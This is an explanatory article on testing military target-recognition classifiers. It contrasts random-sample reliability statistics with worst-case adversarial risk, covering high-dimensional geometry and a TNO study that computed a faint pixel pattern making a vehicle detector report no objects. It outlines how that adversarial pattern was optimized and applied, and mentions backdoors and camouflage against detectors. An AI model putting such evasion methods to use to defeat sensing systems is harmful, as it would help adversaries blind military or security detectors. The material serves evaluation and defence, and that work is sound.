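# Average-case versus worst-case reliability of military classifiers when adversaries choose the inputs

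## How random-sample testing puts a number on a military classifier's reliability

A target recognition classifier is software that detects objects in sensor data and assigns them to classes such as tank, truck or nothing of interest. Armed forces collect far more imagery than their analysts can look at, so they use this software to direct analysts to the parts that matter. A flagship example is Maven, which the US Department of Defense began in 2017. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, Maven automatically detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and helps commands locate them in near real time.

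There are two ways to measure how often a military classifier errs. The average-case failure rate is the expected share of errors when inputs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The worst-case failure rate is the share of errors when an adversary, a side that chooses some of the inputs, picks the most damaging input it can produce. Ordinary testing measures the average-case rate. The statistics behind it are old and simple, and they depend heavily on how testers pick the inputs.

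### What the software reports and how it errs

An optical camera records reflected light. An infrared camera records the heat that objects give off, so a recently driven tank shows up at night. Radar sends out pulses and measures the echoes. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes collected along the sensor's path into a detailed image. It works through cloud and darkness, but the same vehicle can look quite different from a slightly different angle. With any of these sensors, the classifier usually returns a list of detections for each image. Each detection has a box around the suspected object, a class label, and a score for how well the object fits the label.

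Someone must set a decision threshold, the score above which the system raises an alarm. A real target that raises no alarm is a missed target, or false negative. An alarm on something that is not a target is a false alarm, or false positive.

Suppose a test set holds 100 tanks and 900 other objects, and the classifier flags 90 of the tanks and 30 of the other objects. Its recall, the share of real targets it finds, is 90%. Military testers also call this Pd, the probability of detection. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are real targets, is 90 out of 120, or 75%. Its accuracy, the share of all its calls that are correct, is 96%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that never raised an alarm would score 90% on the same set. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) illustrates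 the problem with a terrorism predictor that always predicts no attack, and so would be almost perfectly accurate but useless.

A lower threshold might catch 97 of the 100 tanks but also flag 97 of the other objects, which would cut precision to 50%. Testers plot this tradeoff across all thresholds as a ROC curve, which shows the share of targets found against the share of non-targets flagged. The guidebook doesn't set a universal best point on the curve and instead directs testers to ask the system's future users how much each kind of error matters for the mission. Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of targets among the objects the classifier examines.

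Research papers on object detection tend to report mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 for how well a detector finds and labels objects. Researchers first set a rule for counting a predicted box as correct, commonly that the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. For each class, they then lower the detector's confidence threshold step by step, plot precision against recall, and compute the area under the curve. The mAP is the mean of these areas over all classes. It is useful for ranking detectors, but it is not a probability. A mAP of 0.9 does not mean that nine in ten calls are correct, so it cannot be used as a pass rate in a reliability calculation.

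For that calculation, testers need a fixed threshold and a clear pass or fail on every trial. If each trial is one tank coming into view and a miss counts as a failure, the result applies only to recall at that threshold. Measuring false alarms requires separate trials on scenes without targets.

### From a clean trial to a reliability claim

The arithmetic comes from factory inspection. *Reliability-Confidence Combinations for Small-Sample Tests of Aerospace Ordnance Items* (Benedict, 1968) traces it to Western Electric and Bell Telephone engineers of the 1920s, who wanted to judge a shipment of components from a small sample. Benedict, of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, applied it to single-use aerospace ordnance, where every test destroys the item and even one failure may be unacceptable.

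Suppose the classifier handles each trial correctly with probability R, and suppose the result of one trial has no bearing on the next. The chance of two successes in a row is R × R, and the chance of n in a row is Rⁿ. Now let R be the lowest reliability the buyer will accept. A classifier at that level would get through n trials without a failure, by luck, with probability Rⁿ, and a worse classifier would have a smaller chance still. The testers choose how much luck to tolerate. If they want confidence C, they make n large enough that the chance of a lucky clean run is no more than 1 − C:

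Rⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing gives the zero-failure rule:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up to a whole number.

For 99% reliability at 95% confidence, ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = −2.9957/−0.01005 ≈ 298.07, so the testers need 299 trials without a failure. For 99.9% reliability at 90% confidence, ln(0.10)/ln(0.999) = −2.3026/−0.0010005 ≈ 2,301.4, so they need 2,302. The same rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure, which at confidence C is 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n). *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, lists 29, 299 and 2,995 failure-free trials as enough to bound the rate below 10%, 1% and 0.1% at 95% confidence, so each tenfold reduction in the bound takes about ten times as many trials.

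The 95% confidence level means that a classifier less than 99% reliable would pass such a test at most one time in twenty. It is easily misread as the probability that this particular classifier is at least 99% reliable. Calculating that probability requires an assumption about how reliable classifiers tend to be before testing. Benedict calculated it for the case where every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, and got 1 − Rⁿ⁺¹. For 299 trials without a failure, that is 95.1%, so the misreading does little harm here, although the starting assumption is open to dispute.

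A reliability figure means little without its confidence level. Benedict's example was a test of five items with no failures. That result supports 90% reliability at 41% confidence, 50% reliability at 97% confidence, and any number of pairs in between.

The test also often fails classifiers that meet the requirement. One whose true reliability is exactly 99% passes the 299-trial test only about once in twenty attempts. To have a 90% chance of passing, a classifier must fail on no more than about one in 2,800 inputs. Testers who expect a few failures can use the full binomial formula, of which the zero-failure rule is the simplest case. If one failure is allowed, showing 99% reliability with 95% confidence takes 473 trials. A related approach estimates the failure rate with a margin of error. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems against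 a probability model of their operating conditions, a system passes if its observed failure rate plus the margin is under the limit. If the limit is 1% and the true failure rate is about half that, the formula gives roughly 770 random test cases.

### What the rule takes for granted

The rule assumes that the trials are independent draws from the operating distribution, which is the mix of inputs, with their frequencies, that the system will meet in use. Independence allows the multiplication that produces Rⁿ. Drawing every trial from the same distribution allows a single R for all of them, which is the average reliability over easier and harder images. The test result applies in the field only if the mix of inputs there is the same. Nothing in the formula depends on where the system will be used, so 299 desert images classified without error give the same "99% reliability at 95% confidence"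 whether the system goes to a desert or to a forest in winter.

Defense test rules are meant to ensure this match by controlling the test data. The *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI-enabled systems, requires testers to hold an independent test set that shares no instance with the developers' data. The developers may not see the test set, and it must be "operationally representative". Keeping it secret guards against cheating and also keeps the reliability calculation valid. If developers fix a failure and then rerun the same 299 images, the classifier has been fitted to those images, so they no longer count as a fresh random sample.

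The manual also calls for examples unlike the training data, to show how the system copes with changing conditions. These help find weaknesses, but a test set enriched with them no longer has the operating mix, so its raw failure rate is not the average-case failure rate. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* corrects for this by re-weighting the results class by class. Suppose half the test images show desert and half show forest, the system fails on 0.2% of the desert images and 2% of the forest images, and nine-tenths of its real work will be over forest. The raw failure rate is 1.1%, and the re-weighted rate is 1.82%. The accuracy of the re-weighted rate depends on the nine-tenths estimate.

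Each round of retraining also makes the measured R out of date, because that R applies to a version that is no longer in service. According to the guidebook, fielded models will be retrained continually.

### When 300 frames are not 300 trials

For ordnance, the number of trials was the obstacle. Benedict estimated that demonstrating 99.9% reliability at only 70% confidence would mean destroying about 1,200 items per type of test, and judged that prohibitive in many cases. Running a classifier on a stored image costs almost nothing, and video supplies many images quickly. Ten seconds of footage at 30 frames a second yields 300 frames, one more than the error-free run needed to claim 99% reliability at 95% confidence. But those frames show the same vehicle in the same light from nearly the same angle. If the classifier gets the first one right, it will very probably get the next one right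 too, so the chance of a run without errors is far higher than Rⁿ.

Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which correlation shrinks a sample. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry the same information. For groups of equal size, the usual formula for the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per vehicle and ρ is the correlation between results on two frames of the same vehicle. The table shows the results of using this formula for 300 frames without a failure, 30 for each of ten vehicles, and putting the effective sample size into the zero-failure rule. The results are approximate, but the direction and rough size of the effect are right.

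| Correlation between frames of one vehicle | Effective number of trials | Reliability supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (frames unrelated) | 300 | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 96.2% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 86% |
| 1 (all 30 succeed or fail together) | 10 | 74% |

The size of the correlation depends on the data, and it is sometimes small. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) includes a check of this kind on pass/fail missions by AI agents. Across 19 combinations of agent and test condition, the largest design effect was 1.15, which made the confidence intervals about 7% too narrow and changed none of the conclusions. Those missions were separate, though, and consecutive frames of one truck are much less likely to be independent.

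When a test produces no failures, testers can't check whether the results are independent by looking for patterns in when failures occur, because the correlation is undefined. They have to argue for independence from how many different vehicles, sites, days and sensor passes the images cover. A cautious tester would use the number of vehicles rather than frames as the sample size. Even then, ten tanks from one depot support a claim about that depot's tanks more than about tanks in general.

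The split between training and test data has the same problem. Two neighbouring frames are different instances, so a developer could train on one and a tester could test on the other without violating a literal reading of a ban on shared instances. The classifier would then be tested on a scene almost identical to one in its training data. Splitting the data by vehicle or by collection flight prevents this.

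The assumption of independence can also fail when a system combines two sensors. If an infrared classifier and a radar classifier each miss 1% of targets, multiplying the two rates gives a joint miss rate of 0.01%. *R-BED* uses a bound that holds for any degree of dependence, which allows a joint rate as high as 1% because both classifiers might miss the same vehicles.

### An adversary who chooses the inputs

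In war, the adversary rather than chance determines some of a classifier's inputs, by deciding where to park its launchers, what to cover them with and which dummy vehicles to place nearby. In *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a report on testing AI for the US Air Force, a National Academies committee noted that an adversary can make the software misclassify an object by altering the environment, without breaking into a computer. The committee thought that tests on held-out data can expose attacks that lower overall performance below the required level. Such tests are much less effective against a backdoor, in which someone tampers with the training data so that the model fails only when a chosen trigger appears. The committee called it intractable to test for every possible trigger.

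Rⁿ therefore no longer describes what happens in the field. Testing 299 random images without an error limits how common misclassified inputs can be in the mix the images were drawn from, but it does not limit how often an opponent who has found such an input can present it.

Testing against an opponent therefore starts with a threat model, which states what the adversary knows, what it can change and what it wants. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure from Sandia National Laboratories in which the assessors fix the threat model, the scope and the rules of engagement at the outset. The result holds for the opponent the assessors had in mind, much as a 299-trial result holds for the mix of inputs sampled.

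An evasion attack changes the input to a trained classifier to cause an error, without altering the model or its training data. Examples include putting a net over a tank or painting a pattern on its roof. In a white-box attack, the adversary has full knowledge of the model, including its learned parameters, and can calculate which changes would be most effective. In a black-box attack, the adversary has no access to the model's internals and must use outside information, such as how the system responds.

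US test rules already account for such opponents. Under the 2024 manual, live-fire testing of AI-enabled systems must include evasion. The guidebook's checklist includes whether test plans can characterize the difference between average and worst-case behavior. Where the government cannot query the model independently, the guidebook recommends tests aimed at poor worst-case performance and suggests that testers use simulation to act as the attacker.

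## Why a classifier that passes random tests can still be easy to defeat

A classifier with an excellent test record can still do far worse on inputs chosen by an adversary than it does on average. Random testing measures how common errors are, but an adversary's success depends on how much it has to change an input to cause one. An image consists of thousands or millions of numbers, and in spaces with that many dimensions, errors can be extremely rare and still lie very close to almost every input.

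### Average risk and adversarial risk

Let x be an input, such as one image, and let loss(x) be the cost of the classifier's answer on it. In the simplest case the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Average risk is the expected loss when x comes at random from the operating distribution:

average risk = E[loss(x)]

With the 0-or-1 loss, this is the average-case failure rate. For adversarial risk, the adversary may replace x with any x′ from a set of changes open to it, for example all images that differ from x by less than some amount:

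adversarial risk = E[max loss(x′)]

The maximum runs over that set. With the 0-or-1 loss, adversarial risk is the share of inputs for which at least one available change causes an error. Suppose a classifier gets 10 of 1,000 unaltered images wrong, and an adversary could cause errors on another 600. The average risk is 1% and the adversarial risk is 61%. Testers who draw images at random estimate the average risk. They never test any x′, so their result would be the same if the adversarial risk were 2% or 100%.

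Adding random changes to the test images doesn't fix this, because the test still measures average error rather than the worst case. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a standard between the average and worst cases, called probabilistic robustness, which requires the classifier to be right for most, but not all, changes around an input. That standard is sensible for weather or sensor noise, but much weaker against an opponent who can search for the few changes that cause errors.

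Measuring adversarial risk requires searching for the worst input x′ near each sampled input x. Any error the search finds is real, but the search can miss errors because finding the nearest one exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no fast general method is known. Most measured adversarial risks are therefore lower bounds.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as an error when an input x is changed to x′. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, distinguish three definitions, in which the classifier's answer on x′ differs from its answer on x, from the true class of x′, or from the true class of x. They nearly agree when the classifier is accurate and the change is too small to alter what the image shows. For target recognition, the natural reference is the true class of the original object, because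 a tank under a net should still be classified as a tank.

### How a rare error can be a short distance away

An image with 10,000 pixel values can be treated as a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values. Adding independent Gaussian noise (random values drawn from a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every pixel value typically moves the image a distance of √(10,000 × 0.1²) = 10. Almost every draw of the noise moves it close to that distance, because the variations in so many independent values average out.

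Suppose that the decision boundary near this image, the surface where the classifier's answer changes, is flat, and that every point beyond it is an error. Call the distance to it d. Only movement straight towards the boundary matters, and the part of the noise that points in that one direction is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation 0.1, however many dimensions there are. The classifier errs when that number exceeds d. If σ is the noise per coordinate and μ is the error rate in noise, then

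d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a share μ of the curve below it. For an error rate of 1 in 1,000 it is −3.09, so d is 0.31. For 1 in a billion it is −6.00, so d is 0.60.

Noise of length 10 therefore crosses the boundary once in a thousand tries, while a push of just over 0.31 straight toward the boundary crosses it every time. The noise is spread over 10,000 directions, so it typically moves the input only about 0.1 toward or away from the boundary. If the adversary's push falls equally on all 10,000 pixels, it changes each one by about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than one of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary digital image.

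More testing does not help much. The table combines the formula with the zero-failure rule for trials at 95% confidence.

| Error rate in noise | Failure-free trials needed to show it | Distance to the boundary | Typical noise length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 0.31 | 10 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 0.48 | 10 |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 3 billion | 0.60 | 10 |

Running a million times as many trials less than doubles the distance. The adversary's advantage comes from the number of dimensions, as *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) illustrates. With noise of 0.1 per coordinate and an error rate of 1%, the boundary is 0.23 away. In three dimensions the typical length of the noise is only 0.17, so the adversary has to change the input by more than the noise typically does. In 3,072 dimensions,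 the size of an image in the CIFAR-10 benchmark of small photographs, the typical length is 5.54, more than 20 times the distance to the boundary.

### What the flat boundary hides

The formula uses the classifier's error rate on noisy copies of one image. Using the classifier's accuracy on images from the field instead gives a meaningless result.

The distance to the nearest error also depends on the shape of the boundary. Suppose the classifier is right on everything within 10.22 of the image and wrong on everything beyond. Noise of typical length 10 would still cause an error about once in 1,000 draws, but the nearest error would be 10.22 away instead of 0.31, and an adversary would gain nothing by choosing the noise's direction. Conversely, random noise might never hit a tiny pocket of errors very close to the image, and the formula would then put the nearest error much too far away.

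Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that when the boundary is flat enough, a push in a random direction must be about √n times as long as the shortest successful push to change the classification, where n is the number of dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, the proof requires a boundary that bends no more sharply than a sphere whose radius is 50,000 times the distance to the boundary. This is a strict condition, but their estimates matched the behavior of the real image networks they tested. They also showed that an adversary who can search only within a random 1% of the directions needs a push about ten times as long as the shortest one. In the example above, that push would be 3.1, less than a third of the length of the noise.

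The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Ford and colleagues apply to classifiers, holds for error regions of any shape. Among regions that contain a given share of the noisy copies, one with a flat boundary leaves the typical noisy copy farthest from an error. At 1 error in 1,000, at least half of the noisy copies must therefore be within 0.31 of an error. In the sphere example, the typical noisy copy is only about 0.22 from an error, although the clean image is more than 10 away. The inequality doesn't limit the distance from the clean image, where an adversary usually starts, so that distance has to be measured.

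### Errors found after 20 million correct answers

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a problem in which they knew the right answer for every possible input (*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*). Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two spheres with the same center, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. They trained a neural network on 50 million random points to tell which sphere a point is on. It made no errors on 20 million new random points, 10 million from each sphere, so by the zero-failure rule its error rate on random points was below about 1.5 in 10 million at 95% confidence.

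They then searched for errors with a program that started from a random point and computed the gradient, the direction in which a small move would increase the network's loss fastest. The program took a small step that way, moved the point back onto its original sphere, and repeated this up to 1,000 times, stopping at the first error. Because every step ended on the same sphere, every error it found was a valid input with the same right answer as the starting point. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error they found was 0.18. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

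Gilmer and colleagues explained this with a simpler network. For a point on the inner sphere, this network's output depends on a weighted average of 500 learned coefficients, with weights set by the point's position. The network is perfect if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside that range. Testing on 20 million random points again found no errors, and the estimated error rate was about 1 in 10²⁰. At a random point the weight is spread over all 500 coefficients, so those that are too high and those that are too low cancel out. An adversary can move the point until most of the weight falls on a few coefficients that are too high.

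With unlimited training data, the same network learned all 500 coefficients correctly and made no errors, so the vulnerability was not inevitable. But training for low average loss doesn't necessarily remove it. When the researchers continued training from a perfect setting, the average loss fell while the worst-case loss rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps they could find errors again.

There is also a proven limit for any classifier on this problem. If a classifier misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. At 1 error in 10 million and 500 dimensions, that expression is about 0.23. Moving errors further away on these spheres requires making fewer of them, and the distance grows very slowly as errors become rarer.

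The limit doesn't carry over directly to real images. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region that contained 1% of the images but was at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors 1.3 away on average. So the geometry of the digits would allow a classifier about as accurate as that network to be much harder to attack.

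### Tests on real image classifiers

Ford and colleagues checked the flat-boundary formula on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network got 1% of noisy copies wrong, and used a gradient search to look for the error nearest to the clean image. The formula implies that the distance to this error should be 2.33 times the noise per pixel, and for most images it was close to that. They concluded that the rate at which these networks fail in noise is enough to explain the nearby errors, without any strange property of the boundary.

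The match is looser for single images. For one photograph of a panda, the network labeled 0.1% of noisy copies as a poodle. The formula put the nearest such error 0.246 away, and a search aimed at the poodle label found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the formula's distance. An estimate that is good on average can therefore greatly overstate how much an attacker must change a particular image to cause an error.

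Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, measured how poorly random noise reveals this kind of weakness. Their attacks made two standard ImageNet networks fail on 94% and 97% of the images. They then applied 2,000 random changes to each vulnerable image, up to ten times as large as the smallest successful attack they had found. These changes caused at least one failure on only 2.5% of the vulnerable images for one network and 1.4% for the other.

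They also proved that if the boundary is flat and ε away, random noise of length at most δ crosses it with probability at most ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2), where n is the number of dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, noise ten times as long as the shortest attack would succeed less than once in 10²² tries.

On CIFAR-10, which has fewer dimensions, the same bound implies that 2,000 random changes of that size should fool the network on at most about 1 image in 5,000. In practice they fooled it on 41% of the vulnerable images. Either the boundaries bend towards the images or the attack missed closer errors, and this measurement can't show which. The flat model correctly predicts the direction of the effect, but its exact probabilities are unreliable.

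Ford and colleagues recommend testing in noise, while Sutton and colleagues call random noise an inefficient detector, because they used noise differently. Ford and colleagues increased the noise until errors appeared, then used the error rate to calculate how far from the original input an attack would lie. This calculation is impossible if the noise is too weak to produce any errors. Ford and colleagues also used noise to expose false defenses. Several published defenses had seemed to work because they disrupted the gradients that attack programs follow, but none of them improved accuracy in noise.

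Testing a classifier in noise can give a misleading picture of how well it resists attack. One MNIST network trained to resist small changes scored 78% in noise, while an ordinary network scored 97%. The evidence also conflicts on whether training with noise makes a classifier harder to attack. Ford and colleagues found a moderate improvement, while Sutton and colleagues found no significant improvement and a large drop in accuracy.

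Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, mapped the boundaries around 100 CIFAR-10 images that their networks classified correctly. For each image they found the direction in which the boundary was closest, then the closest direction at right angles to it, and so on up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew only slowly from one direction to the next, and it usually stayed short in the directions between them. An adversary can therefore choose from many different changes that are nearly as good as the best one.

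The decision boundaries curved both inwards and outwards at every measured point, and they curved more in the directions that attacks use. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked inputs, moved the boundary farther from the inputs and flattened it. This distance depended far more on the training method than on test accuracy. Two classifiers that a buyer is comparing can therefore have the same test score but differ greatly in how easy they are to attack.

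### Whether the geometry is to blame

Some theorists have argued that in high dimensions, correctly classified inputs will unavoidably have misclassified ones nearby. Their proofs rely on concentration of measure, the tendency of most points in many high-dimensional spaces to lie close to any region of moderate size. If the misclassified region is not too small, almost every input is near it. The proofs assume that the images of each class are spread fairly evenly over the space.

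Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested that assumption by shrinking high-resolution photographs to a range of sizes, which changed the number of dimensions but not the content. As resolution rose, the images of each class occupied an exponentially shrinking share of the space, which violates the assumption behind most of the proofs. Yet attacks needed less distortion to reach the same success rate. Forcing a particular wrong label took only slightly more distortion than forcing any wrong label, and the difference shrank as resolution rose. If this holds for military imagery, a sharper sensor could give an adversary more room for small changes. The study did not determine whether the cause is the geometry combined with the data or the design of the networks.

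Estimates on CIFAR-10 also suggest that concentration is a minor factor. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) concluded that it was not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. For changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) estimated that the best possible classifier could have an adversarial risk as low as 6.3%, down from 18.1% under an earlier method, but warned that such a classifier might not be learnable. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) instead proposes that networks are vulnerable because the set of inputs they assign to a class extends in far too many dimensions.

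This dispute matters because, if the geometry made nearby errors inevitable, there would be little point in looking for a robust classifier. Evidence from image benchmarks suggests that such errors are not inevitable, but it gives no reason to think that a classifier trained in the ordinary way and tested on random images is robust.

### A faint pattern that hides vehicles

Most of these experiments used photographs of animals and everyday objects. *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024), a study from the Dutch research organization TNO, used military vehicles. Its data came from a public set of videos showing nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank, several armored vehicles, a self-propelled gun, a pickup truck and an SUV. Each vehicle drove in a circle 100 meters across, at ranges from 1,000 to 4,500 meters. A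 visible-light camera filmed by day, and a mid-wave infrared camera filmed by day and by night.

The researchers trained YOLOv3, an object detector from 2018, to find the vehicles. They then made a single pattern to lay over every frame. Keeping the detector fixed, they adjusted the pattern step by step to make the detector report no objects. After each step they limited the pattern so that no pixel changed by more than 8/255 of the full brightness range. They chose this cap by trial, because the detector still worked fairly well at 4/255 and the pattern became easier to see from 9/255.

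The pattern for the daytime infrared detector was built only from vehicles at 1,500 meters and then applied at the other seven ranges. The mean mAP fell from 0.55 to 0.07. Random noise with the same cap reduced mAP by 0.85% on average. Shuffling the pattern's pixel values reduced it by 16%, compared with 89% for the intact pattern. The shuffled version is the better control because it contains the same changes in different places, while uniform random noise under the same cap can be weaker overall. Most of the damage therefore came from the arrangement of the changes, as expected from the geometry.

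A pattern built on two vehicles, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and the SUV, also worked on the other seven. It cut mean mAP from 0.62 to 0.02 in daytime infrared, from 0.63 to 0.08 at night, and from 0.70 to 0.19 in visible light, with a separate detector and pattern for each. Theory gives some reason to expect one pattern to work on many images. Sutton and colleagues proved, for a simple model with a flat boundary, that in high dimensions a change that pushes one input well past the boundary will very probably do the same to other inputs of its class.

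The patterns were much less effective on a different sensor. The table shows the average reduction in mAP when van Lier and colleagues applied each two-vehicle pattern to each kind of video and tested it against the detector trained for that kind of video.

| Pattern built on | Infrared, day | Infrared, night | Visible, day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared, day | 97% | 39% | 29% |
| Infrared, night | 42% | 87% | 18% |
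| Visible, day | 7% | 2% | 75% |

Both the imagery and the detector change between columns, so we can't tell from the figures which change weakened the pattern. They do show that an adversary who has studied the wrong detector may achieve very little. But a loss of 39% or 42% of mAP would still matter to a commander, so the study understates the effect of such attacks when it describes them as no longer successful.

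The detector's mAP without any pattern ranged from 0.86 at 1,000 meters to 0.10 at 4,500 meters, so it was already close to useless at the longest range. This baseline is probably higher than it would be on new footage, because the training frames came from the same videos as the test frames. The median reduction across ranges is above 95% in the paper's abstract, but about 90% across the seven ranges in its results. These problems don't undermine the main finding, because the drop was about as large at the shorter ranges, where the detector worked well.

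The attack is hard to carry out. Building the pattern required full knowledge of the detector, which van Lier and colleagues suggest an adversary might get from an insider, through cyber theft or by taking apart captured hardware. Using the pattern requires access to the camera or its image stream, for instance through a compromised software update, the supply chain or a maintenance visit. Van Lier and colleagues consider a successful attack of this kind unlikely because military systems have layered security.

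Defenders might also detect the pattern. It adds fine detail that camera optics would normally blur, which could produce larger compressed files or show up in an analysis of the image's frequencies, and trained operators might notice it. A detector that suddenly reports no people or vehicles would also look suspicious. The researchers did not test rain or haze, newer detectors, or systems that find targets by their movement without deep learning. An adversary who can't access the image stream has to alter the vehicle itself, where changes don't have to stay within 8/255 per pixel and realistically couldn't be made that small.

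## The steps from natural change in the inputs to deliberate optimization

Most changes in a fielded classifier's inputs are less precise than the pattern that the TNO researchers computed for their vehicle detector. For example, snow may cover the ground, a crew may throw a net over a launcher, or someone may guess what the software looks for and paint over it. The table orders the kinds of change by how closely each is aimed at the classifier.

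| Step | Who or what drives the change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tested distribution | Chance, within the mix of conditions the testers chose | New images drawn the same way as the test images |
| Natural shift | Season, terrain, sensor or viewing angle | Missiles seen from almost overhead instead of at a slant |
| Ordinary camouflage | An adversary hiding from human eyes | Forest-green paint on a truck |
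| Guesswork | An adversary who guesses what the software relies on | Marines creeping up on a person detector under a cardboard box |
| Trial and error | An adversary who tries disguises and keeps the ones that seem to work | One striped paint scheme replacing another on Russian trucks |
| Optimization on a surrogate | A program that computes a disguise against a stand-in model | A pattern computed against one detector and used on another |
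| Optimization on the real model | A program with access to the fielded model | A pattern computed against the very detector it has to defeat |

The order does not rank the damage. A large natural shift can ruin a classifier that a clumsy disguise would hardly affect.

### Changes that nobody aims at the classifier

In December 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental target recognition program that had worked well in ideal conditions. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program's first data came from a sensor searching for one surface-to-surface missile from a slanted angle. When a second sensor then searched for several missiles from nearly overhead, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

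The 90% in the headline was the program's reported confidence in its own answers, not a test score or an expected accuracy. This confidence worried Simpson more than the low accuracy did, and with reason, because a decision threshold would have let many of these errors through.

Simpson blamed the training data. Armed forces may have a lot of overhead imagery and very little of anything else, and pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to collect than pictures of pedestrians. He gives no sample size, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so we can't tell which caused the drop. But the program was wrong about three times in four even though no opponent was involved.

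With ordinary camouflage, an opponent changes the inputs deliberately, but to fool people. In the First World War, the Royal Navy painted ships in "dazzle" patterns so that observers would misjudge their speed and heading. How well camouflage works against software depends mostly on the training images. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's Military Academy, told RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, that a classifier learns to associate colors, patterns and textures with labels. Forest-green paint and the "Z" that marks Russian vehicles in Ukraine would be obvious cues. Paint that hides a truck from a pilot can therefore help a classifier recognize it, if the classifier was trained on thousands of trucks in the same paint.

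### Guessing what the software looks for

Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test in which Marines tried to evade a detector by guesswork. The account came from Phil Root, an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and is quoted in Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. DARPA was developing software to detect people approaching an infantry squad. A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to reach the robot and touch it without being detected.

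All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. According to Scharre, the software had learned what a walking person looks like and little else. A human guard would have noticed a moving box at once.

If the eight approaches were independent trials, the zero-failure rule would put the detector's chance of catching such an approach below about 31%, at 95% confidence. They weren't independent, since two Marines shared a box, so the real bound is weaker. The story comes from one official's recollection, and its details vary. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*, Scharre describes one Marine under the box instead of two. He told Task & Purpose that the test does not indicate what AI could do in 2023.

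The Marines also had an advantage that few opponents would have. They had supplied the training data themselves, so they knew it contained no somersaults.

Russia may have been using the same approach in wartime when it laid tires on the wings of parked aircraft, a practice that appeared in images from 2023. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have trouble recognizing a plane with tires on its wings, but she gave no failure rate.

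### The striped trucks of 2026

In 2026, Russian military trucks began to appear in high-contrast zebra stripes. Ukraine was using attack drones against Russian logistics up to 200 kilometers behind the front, including on roads shared with civilian traffic. One of these drones, the US-made Hornet, reportedly costs about $6,000. Its operator selects an object, which AI may have flagged, and the drone then dives on it by itself, so one person could oversee several drones at once.

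The stripes make a truck more conspicuous to people. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that they push the vehicles "out of distribution", meaning the trucks no longer look like the images the classifier learned from. De Cubber expects patterns missing from the training data would certainly affect the detector. He also noted that the defender can't simply train its software to recognize vehicles more loosely. A classifier trained on military buses should not label school buses as military.

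Both experts give plausible reasons to expect performance to change, but little indication of how much. Shuffling the pixels of the TNO pattern removed most of its effect, so a strange pattern is not necessarily effective. Those changes were faint, however, while paint can cover most of a truck's visible surface.

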